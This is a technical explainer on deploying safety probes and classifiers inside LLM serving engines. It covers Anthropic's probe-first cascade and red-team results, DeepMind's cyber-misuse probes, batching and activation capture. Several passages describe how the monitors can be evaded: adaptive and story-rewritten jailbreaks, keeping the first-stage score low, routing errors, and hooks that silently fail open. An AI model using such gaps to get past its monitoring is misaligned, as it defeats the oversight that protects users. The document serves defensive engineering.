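Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the low-compute classifier with a linear probe that reads all layers of the served model. They had to adapt its training because the labels described whole exchanges, while the probe had to score each token as it arrived. Many harmful exchanges start with the same harmless sentences as innocent ones, so a standard training method would push the probe towards scoring these openings as 50% likely to be harmful. The team instead gave most weight in training to tokens the probe already scored as harmful, so it could give a harmless opening a low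 score without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. The probe did best with both changes. In use, it keeps a moving average, which requires storing one number per request instead of sixteen.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe that read all layers outperformed both the probes that read fewer layers and the lower-compute classifier. It did almost as well as the main classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

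The probe and the main classifier also made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The production version makes use of this. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to the main classifier, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic as a shadow deployment, in which the system reaches verdicts but doesn't act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated requests.

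The formula also explains the saving. A probe costs almost nothing, so c₁ is close to zero:

C = 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

The old cascade's compute use was 0.433, or 7.9 times as much, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction in the paper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that rebuilding the main classifier cut its compute use by a factor of three, but their overall figures imply a factor of about 2.3.

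Anthropic estimates that the total would be about 1% of the cost of running the served model if it used the system for Claude Opus 4. In the running example, a classifier with 1 billion parameters would add 12.5% to the model's arithmetic if it read every exchange once, and 0.7% if it read only the 5.5% that are escalated. The 0.7% figure assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. They may well be longer, since every extra token gives the probe another chance to cross its threshold, and the added arithmetic would then be greater.

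| System | Cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic says that the newest system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, based on a rate of 0.05% compared with 0.38% from 2025. But the rebuilt version of the original design refused 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer harmless requests than the newest one.

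Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to look for a single method of getting the model to answer eight dangerous questions. In the table, a serious attack is a method that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-first system and found one such method, which took 30 hours to develop. No method got the model to answer all eight questions.

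Red-teamers found eight serious attacks on the three newer systems in a total of 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for the 2025 design, which suggests a real improvement. But the counts are small, and the differences among the three could easily be chance. If the probe-first system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade before it, red-teamers would still find one serious attack or none in 198,000 queries almost half the time. The campaigns also differed in their rewards and in some of the questions. A bounty programme doesn't reach every attacker, either. No participant found a method that answered all eight questions against the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

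### What escalation does to a live reply

A cascade saves money because the expensive classifier doesn't run on most exchanges. As a result, when the probe does trigger the classifier, it hasn't yet processed any of the exchange. Suppose the probe's average in the running example crosses the threshold at the 100th token of the reply. The classifier then has to process the 8,192 tokens of the prompt and the 100 tokens of the reply before it can return a verdict. If this takes 250 ms, the verdict arrives twelve tokens after the crossing.

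The server can hold those tokens back, which causes a short pause, or send them unchecked. Either way, the classifier doesn't delay the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate. The operator could avoid the pause by running the classifier on every exchange with its own KV cache, but that would bring back the computation that the cascade was built to avoid.

The second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier recognises 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. An attacker who can keep the probe's score low doesn't have to fool the classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out this risk for cascades in general. Because of it, the first threshold has to be low enough to send a good deal of harmless traffic to the second stage.

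### Google DeepMind's probes and the problem of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the prompt. This misuse is hard to identify because a request to find weaknesses in a program may come from the people who maintain it.

The main problem was prompt length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because activations for long ones take up so much memory. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts containing whole software projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, over a hundred times the length of the prompt in the running example.

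| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the text | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
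| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The results follow from the formulas. Probes that average over the whole prompt miss an attack surrounded by harmless tokens. Probes that respond to peaks detect the attack, but they also respond to peaks in harmless code. Averaging over short windows and then taking the maximum avoids most errors of both kinds, and Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further tests. They write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but their results show the opposite.

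The moving average did badly here, although Anthropic relies on one. Anthropic's probe may not have the same fault, because it reads every layer and was trained to judge streams, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test a probe of that kind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

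The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The chosen probe's false-alarm rate of 1.2% on long harmless prompts is still high for this purpose, since it would flag about 12,000 out of every million. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompt, made fewer errors overall, but the probe costs over 10,000 times less to run.

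Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and uses Flash to classify only those in between. In Anthropic's version, by contrast, the probe's score alone never determines the outcome for a suspicious exchange.

According to the paper's main chart, the best setting deferred 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Under the cascade formula, the system costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything if the figure is 8%, and about a thirty-third as much if it is 3%. The error rates are also so uncertain that the ranges for most of the settings Kramár and colleagues compared overlap.

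Deliberate attacks remain a weak point. The researchers had another Gemini model rewrite harmful requests as stories, and kept only the rewrites that still led to a harmful answer. The chosen probe missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%. Both did better on a list of known jailbreaks, where the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%. In conversations that started innocently and turned harmful over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%.

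An attacker can also try again. After Kramár and colleagues optimised the instructions for their attacking model, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. When they let the attacker learn from its failures over several rounds, it did no better than if it had repeated the first step independently. If each attempt had the same 26% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure is lower because some requests are harder than others. A monitor that judges each prompt separately can't detect that someone has already failed nine times. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

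### What the companies run

Kramár and colleagues reported in January 2026 that their findings had informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. However, the test results above come from research datasets, not live traffic.

OpenAI also screens in two tiers. Its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a fast classifier that looks for a topic, such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute to check the exchanges the first selects. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that the first stage of their own design differs in looking for jailbreaks rather than topics. A topic filter is hard to evade by making a question sound innocent, because innocent biology questions also go to the second tier. But the escalation rate depends on what people ask about. In an app for biology students, almost everything would go to the second tier,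 and the cascade would save almost no compute.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has additional safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to its November 9 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Classifiers also screened prompts in the earlier Fable 5, and according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, they flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building advanced AI.

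With this arrangement, the difference between the public model and the restricted one depends on how Anthropic serves them. A routing error that sent a Fable user's request to a Mythos configuration could remove the additional safeguards without any change to the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had already found in their own tests that infrastructure faults can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. They recommend testing the system end to end.

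Operators can update classifiers quickly when a new attack appears. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak technique that had led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic already knew about this technique, and the results from Gemini show that a classifier can do much worse on an unfamiliar one.

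By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks, which applies to the training of a future model, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

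The pause is a reason to interpret the favourable results from December 2025 narrowly, since those tests covered Sonnet 4.5 and questions about weapons of mass destruction. A more capable model can give more dangerous help when an attack succeeds, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next, even if the classifier works just as well.

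## Continuous batching: matching activations to requests and stopping one of them

A probe's score is useful only if the operator knows which request it belongs to, and continuous batching makes that harder to establish.

### From fixed batches to continuous ones

Older engines collected a fixed batch of requests, ran prefill for all of them and then decoded until the last reply was finished. Suppose a batch contains the running example and a request with a 50-token reply. The short reply finishes after about one second, but its place in the batch is wasted for the next nine. A request that arrives just after the batch starts has to wait more than ten seconds. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), who introduced vLLM in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, add that simple versions of this method pad all requests to the same length, which wastes computation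 and memory.

With continuous batching, the engine removes finished requests after every step and adds waiting ones. If there is enough memory, a new request waits for one step, or 20 ms in the example. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Orca, a serving system from 2022, and calls it iteration-level batching.

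The gains can be large. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which vLLM had 20.5 times the throughput of a fixed batch of 32 requests in Hugging Face's software. But vLLM also manages memory differently and uses different code on the chip, and the test did not separate these effects, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from batching alone.

### Splitting long prompts

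With continuous batching, if the engine processes a long prompt in one step, every reply in progress pauses until that step ends. Agrawal and colleagues call this a generation stall and recorded stalls of several seconds with a 34-billion-parameter model in the version of vLLM current at the time.

Chunked prefill, one of the two main techniques presented in *SARATHI* (2023), spreads the prompt over several steps. The engine limits the number of tokens per step, gives each ongoing reply its one token, and fills the rest with part of a waiting prompt. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens and 63 other users are receiving replies when the example prompt arrives. Each step then has room for 1,985 prompt tokens, so the 8,192 tokens take five steps. If prefill takes 300 ms in total, the other users get five slow steps of 60 ms or a little more instead of one pause of 300 ms.

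*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) explains that the user with the long prompt gets the first token somewhat later than after one uninterrupted prefill. The benefit comes under load, when mixed steps keep the chip busy and shorten the queue for everyone.

An operator may be using chunked prefill without having chosen it. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide, the current engine turns it on by default whenever possible. In the older versions that Anwar and Keshvadi tested, the setting depended on the context length or the chip's memory, so the same software could behave differently on two machines.

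With chunking, a probe receives the prompt in pieces, each batched with other users' tokens. A probe that averages over the prompt has to keep its running total between steps. A probe that reads only the last prompt token has to wait for the final chunk, and must not treat the end of an earlier chunk as the end of the prompt. Chunking also has an advantage, because the engine can stop before it computes most of the later chunks if a probe that reads every token detects a harmful request in the first one.

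### Six rows from three users

Gordic describes how vLLM joins all the tokens of a step into one long "super sequence". The attention code keeps each request's tokens separate, but each layer outputs the activations as a single table with one row per token and no label showing which request a row belongs to.

Take a step with six rows. Request A is the running example, which has reached the 100th token of its reply. Request B has a prompt of ten tokens, of which the engine has processed four and is now processing four more. Request C has a prompt of 20 tokens and has just received the first token of its reply. The scheduler knows the following about them:

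| Request | Rows in this step (n) | Tokens already processed (c) | Prompt length (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8,291 | 8,192 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Undercurrent, the library by Khatri, uses these numbers to label each row. It goes through the requests in the order in which their rows appear and keeps a counter, the offset, which starts at 0. For the *i*-th token of a request, counting from 0, it computes:

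row = offset + i

position = c + i

If the position is P or higher, the token belongs to the reply, and position − P is its place in the reply. After each request, the library adds n to the offset.

For A, the offset is 0, so row 0 holds position 8,291. This position is past the prompt, and since 8,291 − 8,192 = 99 and counting starts at 0, it is the 100th reply token. The offset rises to 1. B gets rows 1 to 4, with positions 4 to 7, and the offset rises to 5. C gets row 5.

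| Row | Request | Position | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 8,291 | Reply token 100 |
| 1 | B | 4 | Prompt |
| 2 | B | 5 | Prompt |
| 3 | B | 6 | Prompt |
| 4 | B | 7 | Prompt, but not its last token |
| 5 | C | 20 | Reply token 1 |

In the next step, B needs only two rows for the rest of its prompt, and C moves up from row 5 to row 3. The library therefore has to repeat the calculation at every step. It does so once per step, at the first layer it reads, and reuses the result for the other layers.

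### When a row goes to the wrong request

Code that assumes each request has exactly one row would often work, because the assumption is true whenever all requests are in decode. In the six-row step, however, it would assign row 1 to B and row 2 to C. C's probe would then score a token from B's prompt, and C's own token, in row 5, would go unchecked. If B is asking for help with a weapon, the engine might cut off C's harmless reply and let B's continue.

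Nothing would crash, because every row has the same length and produces a plausible score. The wrong score can also last longer than one step, since a MultiMax probe keeps its highest value until the request ends. If the operator logs the verdict, it becomes a false record against C's account based on another customer's text.

To guard against this, Khatri's library raises an error if the scheduler lists a request it has no record of, creates a new probe object for each request, and rejects probe code that stores data in a list or dictionary shared between requests. Khatri also tested the row calculation on hand-built examples, including prompts split into chunks, reused rows and requests that miss a step.

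When the KV cache is full, vLLM can remove a request from the batch, discard its cached keys and values, and compute them again later. A probe could then receive the same tokens twice, which would not affect a maximum score but would count those tokens double in an average. Token positions jump back to a lower number when this happens, so a probe that stores the last position it read can skip the repeats.

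### Stopping one request

Suppose A's probe reads layer 16 and its score crosses the threshold at row 0. That row corresponds to the 100th token of the reply, which the engine chose at the end of the previous step. With streaming, the user probably has that token already. The current step is producing token 101.

The engine can't take A out of the batch at this point. All six rows go through the remaining 20 layers together, and the scheduler chooses requests only between steps. In vLLM's source code, the engine queues abort messages and handles them after the forward pass, before it processes the new tokens. An abort that arrives in time may therefore keep token 101 out of the reply. If it arrives slightly later, the token goes out and the scheduler may already have put A into the next step. Khatri expects a few extra tokens under heavy load.

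How the operator sets up the engine can add to this delay. If the engine runs in a separate process from the probe, Khatri's library collects the activations after each step, which can delay the verdict by up to one step. Some engines also prepare the next step before the current one has finished, so the chip never waits for the scheduler. AWS Neuron's *Async Scheduling and Async Execution* describes a version that works one step ahead. In the example, each additional step adds 20 ms and one more token.

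Extra tokens matter less if the front-end server learns of the verdict too and cuts the stream immediately.

Khatri demonstrated an abort with a simple probe for toxic language, which read the last prompt token in GPT-2. The probe scored an insult at 0.991 out of 1 and stopped the request after GPT-2 had generated one token, a line break, out of a maximum of 20. The test ran one request at a time in Hugging Face's software, where aborts are simpler than in vLLM. It is weak evidence of how well detection works in practice, since probes of this kind classified only 74% to 78% of test comments correctly.

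### One slow probe and 64 users

A probe that takes a long time to reach a verdict causes a bigger problem. Suppose the batch contains 64 requests and the probe for one of them takes 250 ms, the timeout in Khatri's sample configuration. If the probe is inline, all 64 requests wait:

64 × 0.25 s = 16 request-seconds

Only 250 ms of this delay affects the request that the probe is checking. If the probe runs asynchronously, no request waits, but the server may send about 13 tokens of the checked reply (250 ms / 20 ms per token = 12.5) before the probe finishes.

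Running the probe only once per request doesn't solve the problem. If all 64 requests resemble the example, each takes 512 steps, so on average one finishes and another replaces it every eight steps. The engine would generate tokens for 160 ms, wait 250 ms for the new request's probe, and start again. Ignoring prefill time, throughput would fall by 61%, and each reply would take about 26 seconds instead of 10. A slow inline probe therefore reintroduces pauses this long, which chunked prefill is meant to prevent.

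Khatri's library warns operators about such waits in vLLM and recommends running the probe either asynchronously or inline without a timeout. The inline option makes sense only for probes that finish quickly, because the batch still waits for them.

A better arrangement would delay only request A. The front-end server can do this by holding back A's text while the engine continues with all 64 requests. At worst, the engine computes 13 tokens that go unread. Alternatively, the scheduler could leave A out of the next few steps. vLLM already does something similar when a reply has to follow a formal grammar, such as that of a data format. Gordic explains that the scheduler skips such a request until the grammar is ready, trying again at the next step. Khatri's library has no way to pause a request and can only abort it.

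### The right row from the wrong tensor

A probe can also read the correct row and still get the wrong numbers. Each layer normally passes on the finished residual stream, which the next layer rescales. For Llama-family models, vLLM saves time by leaving the last addition, of the feed-forward block's output, to the next layer, which combines it with the rescaling in a fused operation. The values a layer passes on are therefore not yet the finished residual stream.

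As a result, each layer returns two tensors (tables of numbers). The first contains the output of the feed-forward block, and the second contains the residual stream before that output is added. A hook, which is code that runs whenever a layer finishes, would normally mistake the first tensor for the residual stream.

For example, suppose each token has two numbers, the stream so far is (10, −4), and the feed-forward block produces (0.5, 1). The probe should read the sum, (10.5, −3), but the hook gives it (0.5, 1). A probe that adds the two numbers would get 1.5 instead of 7.5. The engine reports no error because both vectors have the same number of entries.

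Khatri's library adds the two tensors itself. It has to store the result separately because vLLM soon overwrites both. If a layer returns anything other than such a pair or a single tensor, the library stops with an error.

To check the result, Khatri built a tiny Llama model and a tiny GPT-2 model with random weights and ran each in both vLLM and Hugging Face's software. For the same prompt, the residual streams from the two systems must match to within a relative error of 0.001 at every token in the first and last layers. Reading the feed-forward output by mistake would produce an error of around 1 (0.99 in the two-number example). The library passed this test on an Nvidia L4 chip.

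The test needs no trained probe or labelled data, so an operator could repeat it after every engine update. Repeating it is worthwhile because the library relies on undocumented parts of vLLM that can change between versions. However, Khatri used 32-bit numbers and very small models. Production engines usually use shorter number formats, and the rounding differences would require a looser limit.

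### What Khatri measured

Khatri measured the library's speed with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a laptop CPU. Each run generated 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts. Without probes, the model produced 21.3 tokens per second. With up to eight probes attached, throughput stayed within 7% of that and was slightly higher in several cases. Differences of this size are mostly noise, and Khatri doesn't claim a specific overhead.

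The time spent inside each probe is more informative. A probe that calculates the length of an activation vector took 0.024 ms, and a small neural network took 0.16 ms. Eight of these networks added 1.28 ms per token, or 2.7% of the step.

These figures could look very different in a large batch, because the delay grows with the number of activations the probes read. With eight layers and 64 requests, there are 512 of them per decode step:

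512 × 0.16 ms = 82 ms

At that speed, the probes would take four times as long as the 20 ms step. A faster processor would reduce the time, and handling all 64 rows in one operation would reduce it much more. Khatri's speed test couldn't show this effect because it used Hugging Face's software, which this library runs one request at a time.

Khatri's slow asynchronous probe took 100 ms per activation and had a queue of four. The outcome of the experiment depended on the rule for handling a full queue. Coverage is the share of processed tokens that the probe evaluated.

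| Rule for a full queue | Last token after | Request complete after | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 2.96 s | 2.96 s | – |
| Discard the oldest activation | 2.67 s | 3.11 s | 48% |
| Discard the newest activation | 2.69 s | 3.11 s | 50% |
| Make the model wait | 5.96 s | 6.44 s | 100% |

The default rule is to discard the oldest activation, which keeps the probe close to the current token. With either discard rule, a MultiMax probe would have only about an even chance of reading the single token that shows a passage is harmful. Making the model wait for the probe avoids this loss, but effectively turns an asynchronous probe into an inline one. Khatri recommends making the model wait when collecting data and in tests without live users.

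With a probe, each request took nearly half a second longer to complete after its last token, because the library waits for the probe to process the activations left in the queue. A longer queue would lose fewer activations but delay the verdict. At the default length of 32, the queue would have lost almost none in this test, since each request produced only 63 activations, but the verdict would have arrived about three seconds after the reply ended. Over a reply of 512 tokens, the probe would again have missed nearly half of the activations.

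### Limits, and evidence from a real GPU

The vLLM part of the library is still experimental. Khatri has validated it only with a single worker, the process that runs the model on one chip. By default, the library won't run with several workers, which rules out models too large for one chip. It also can't use CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of chip operations that vLLM normally replays to save time. The replay skips the hooks, so an operator has to run without it and loses some speed before any probe runs. Khatri has specified a test with Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia's A100 or H100 but hasn't run it, so there are no figures for the library's overhead on a GPU.

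Yu and colleagues report that their library, DMI-Lib, adds less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) run the probes inside vLLM, on the same chip as the model, which avoids copying activations out.

The probes are short logical rules about features such as "the text contains a promotional offer". For each request, the system uses one bit to store whether a feature has occurred so far, or two bits to store whether it has occurred at least twice. It indexes these bits by the slot number that vLLM's scheduler gives the request, so continuous batching and chunked prefill work as usual. The system doesn't have to search for the right row, but it must clear the bits when a new request takes over the slot.

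Spanioli and David ran 1,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, a model about the size of the one in the running example, using one A100. The engine kept 97% of its normal throughput. At 8 requests per second, the 99th-percentile time per output token was 5.5% higher than without probes.

In another test, 1,000 ordinary linear probes averaged activations over the prompt in all 42 layers. Throughput fell by 15% when the system stored every layer's activations until the end of the step, but by only 4% when it updated the probes' scores after each layer. The second method also reduced memory per request from 588 KB to 3.9 KB, because it kept one running score per probe instead of an average activation for every layer.

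The logical rules were right in 80.5% of cases on 24 text classification tasks, such as recognising spam and clickbait, compared with 83.8% for a simple linear probe on one layer. Spanioli and David haven't tested the rules on live safety monitoring. They also had to invent most of the 1,000 rules used in the speed test, which doesn't affect the timing but means the test measured only speed.

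## Copying activations out of an optimised GPU engine

Once a monitor has located the right row of activations, it can either copy the values to the server's main processor (CPU) or evaluate them on the GPU, the chip that runs the model. Both are awkward in a fast engine because monitors usually attach to Python code, and the engine runs most of each step without executing any.

### Recorded forward passes

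A forward pass consists of hundreds of small GPU programs called kernels, each doing one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. In PyTorch, the library that most open models use, Python code on the CPU normally launches the kernels one after another, which is called eager execution. During decode, many kernels finish within microseconds, and the GPU then waits for the CPU to launch the next one.

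CUDA graphs remove most of that wait. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and a CUDA graph is a recording of the kernels that a piece of code launched. The engine records a forward pass at startup and then replays the recording, which takes the CPU very little work. Nvidia's *PyTorch CUDA Graph Integration* reports that programs often run 1.2 to 3 times as fast this way.

A recorded graph fixes the size of every tensor and the memory addresses that the kernels read and write. Engines therefore record graphs for a set of batch sizes and pad each batch to the next size up. If an engine has graphs for 8 and 16 requests, a batch of 13 runs in the 16-request graph with three rows of padding, which a monitor has to ignore.

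An ordinary PyTorch hook is a Python function, so it doesn't run during a CUDA graph replay. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* lists this among the faults that produce no error message. A probe attached this way might score a few warm-up requests at startup and nothing after that. If the rest of the system treats a request without a score as harmless, the monitor fails open for every user.

A hook that copies activations straight to the CPU fails more visibly, because the copy makes the CPU wait for a result from the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Capture Failures*, a graph can't record any operation that does this, so the recording stops.

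Recording can also fix plain numbers at their original values. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a program records the calculation 2³ and then replays it to compute 2⁴ and 2⁵. Both replays return 8, because the exponent is part of the recording. A probe's threshold would be fixed in the same way if the code passed it to the kernel as an ordinary Python number. An operator who lowered the threshold after a new attack would see the new value in the settings, but the GPU would still use the old one. Keeping the threshold in GPU memory and overwriting it there avoids this problem.

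### Turning the graphs off

The simplest way to make hooks work is to run the engine eagerly, as Khatri's library does in vLLM. vLLM-Lens, an open-source plugin for interpretability research on large models, does the same, according to *ProbeX*, one developer's repository for running a safety probe inside vLLM and SGLang.

*ProbeX* reports that when the server handles one request at a time, running without graphs increases the time per output token by 194% in vLLM and by 76% in SGLang. In a different kind of test, vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM. It generated 1,000 replies in large batches with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and copied out one layer's activations for every token.

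Batch size probably explains most of this gap. The CPU can launch kernels ahead of the GPU, so an eager step takes roughly as long as the slower of the CPU's launching and the GPU's computation. Suppose a step for a single request takes 7 ms with graphs, about what Yu and colleagues measured for a model like the one in the running example. Without graphs, a 194% increase makes it 20.6 ms, which is the time the CPU needs to launch all the kernels. With 64 requests in the batch, the GPU in the example is already busy for 20 ms, so launching adds only 0.6 ms. Turning graphs off therefore slows generation most on a quiet server, where a single user gets text at about a third of the normal speed.

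Faster GPUs make the problem worse because they finish each kernel sooner, while the CPU takes as long as before to launch the next one. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), a post by SGLang's developers, shows the problem even in prefill. On four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a 120-billion-parameter model processed single prompts 1.93 times as fast with a full graph as without one. The processing time barely changed over a 32-fold range of prompt lengths, so launching kernels must have taken longer than the arithmetic.

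SGLang also has a compromise, the breakable graph. The engine stops recording before an operation it can't record, runs that operation eagerly, then resumes recording. Ordinary Python runs in these gaps on every replay, so a probe could run there. In the same test, prefill with gaps was 1.70 times as fast as eager execution and took about 14% longer than with a full graph. The slowdown can be larger elsewhere. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that EasySteer, a tool for altering activations in vLLM, loses up to 39% of throughput when it has to split the graph this way.

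### How much data there is to move

The alternative is to record the copying in the graph. Copying within the GPU is fast, but the data then has to reach the CPU over a slower connection, usually PCIe.

In the running example, one token produces 8,192 bytes of activations per layer, or 295 KB across all 36 layers. When 64 requests are in decode and each step takes 20 ms, the engine runs 50 steps per second:

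64 requests × 36 layers × 8,192 bytes × 50 steps = 0.94 GB per second

Prefill produces data much faster because it processes many tokens at once. If the engine takes 300 ms for the 8,192 prompt tokens, it handles about 27,000 tokens per second, compared with 3,200 in decode.

| What leaves the GPU | Whole prompt | Rate during prefill | Rate during decode, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 MB | 0.22 GB/s | 0.03 GB/s |
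| Four layers | 268 MB | 0.89 GB/s | 0.10 GB/s |
| All 36 layers | 2.4 GB | 8.1 GB/s | 0.94 GB/s |
| Seven vectors of this size from every layer | 16.9 GB | 56 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s |
| One 4-byte score per token | 33 KB | 0.0001 GB/s | 0.00001 GB/s |

Suppose the link carries 50 GB per second, a realistic rate for a server with Nvidia's H100. It can easily carry the residual stream during both prefill and decode. Copying seven vectors from each layer uses only 13% of the link's capacity during decode, but requires more than its full capacity during prefill.

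Yu and colleagues found the same pattern. Hugging Face's software can return all hidden states, but the model has to wait while the software copies them, which slowed prefill by 106% and a decode step by only 11%. PyTorch hooks, which also interfere with the optimised execution, slowed both by about 115%. In decode, then, most of the slowdown from hooks comes from losing the optimisations rather than from the volume of data.

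Attention weights, which record how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, are far larger. The example model has 32 attention heads per layer, so a full table for the 8,192-token prompt would take 8,192 × 8,192 × 32 × 2 bytes, or 4.3 GB, per layer and 155 GB in total. Fast engines never store this table. Blum and colleagues wrote a version of the attention kernel that outputs only the weights above a threshold. It increased the average time between tokens by 4.9%, whereas computing the weights a second time increased it by 22.7%.

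Many probes need very little of this data. A probe that reads only the last prompt token needs 8 KB from one layer, however long the prompt is. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the repository for a plugin that reads and changes activations in vLLM, reports that the delay from reading only the last token doesn't grow with the prompt.

### DMI-Lib's ring buffer

DMI-Lib, a library by Yu and colleagues, is built for users who want to capture all activations. A developer adds a marker to the model's code wherever a tensor should be captured, and the engine records each marker as a copy kernel in the CUDA graph. The captured data then moves to the CPU.

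1. The copy kernel writes the tensor into a ring buffer, a reserved area of GPU memory. When the writing position reaches the end of the area, it returns to the start and reuses space that the CPU has already emptied.
2. The kernel adds a 64-byte note that gives the tensor's position and length and marks it as ready.
3. A thread on the CPU keeps checking for these notes. Once enough data is ready, it transfers the data in bulk while the GPU continues with the model.
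4. Another thread moves the data into ordinary memory and attaches the request identifiers and token positions. The engine knew these before the step began, and the library keeps them in a queue in the same order as the copies.

The model waits for the CPU only if the ring fills up. Matching rows to requests, which continuous batching makes necessary, also happens separately from the GPU's work.

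In offline tests, where Hugging Face's software processed 500 requests as fast as it could, DMI-Lib captured seven tensors per layer and added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time, while PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60%. Hugging Face's software is slower than vLLM, which leaves more time to copy data without delaying inference. In vLLM, with requests arriving at a moderate rate and DMI-Lib copying every layer's hidden states, the overhead averaged about 6%.

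When Yu and colleagues replaced the ring buffer with Python callbacks, the overhead rose from 1.4% to 22% in prefill and from 5% to 64% in decode. The ring takes up memory that could hold KV caches, so a 2 GB ring reduced the largest batch that fitted on an H100 from 124 requests to 116. The example prompt's activations alone would overflow a ring of that size, so the CPU has to start emptying it before prefill finishes.

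Capturing a tensor can also alter the reply slightly, because a kernel that would have kept a value at high precision inside the chip has to write it to memory in a lower-precision format. With 16-bit numbers, reading the residual stream left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, but reading the attention queries and keys changed it. This is a good reason to attach safety probes to the residual stream.

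DMI-Lib is a research preview, according to the project's code repository, *DMI*. It supports a few model families and currently sends activations to a database, which suits research and later review better than stopping a reply. Low-latency delivery to online monitors is planned but not yet available.

IBM's plugin has moved to a similar design. Yu and colleagues found an earlier version unusable because, even at one request per second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token as with plain vLLM. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a new version in *vLLM Hook v1*. That version, released in November, records its copying in the CUDA graph by default and writes to fixed buffers, so the older measurements no longer apply. Ko, Fang and colleagues say its decode overhead is small but give no figure.

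### When the link is full

A larger ring buffer only postpones an overload. If the seven-vector setup in the table produces 56 GB per second and the link carries 50, a 2 GB ring fills in about a third of a second, roughly the length of one prefill. Once the ring is full, the model has to pause until space frees up, or the monitor misses some of the data.

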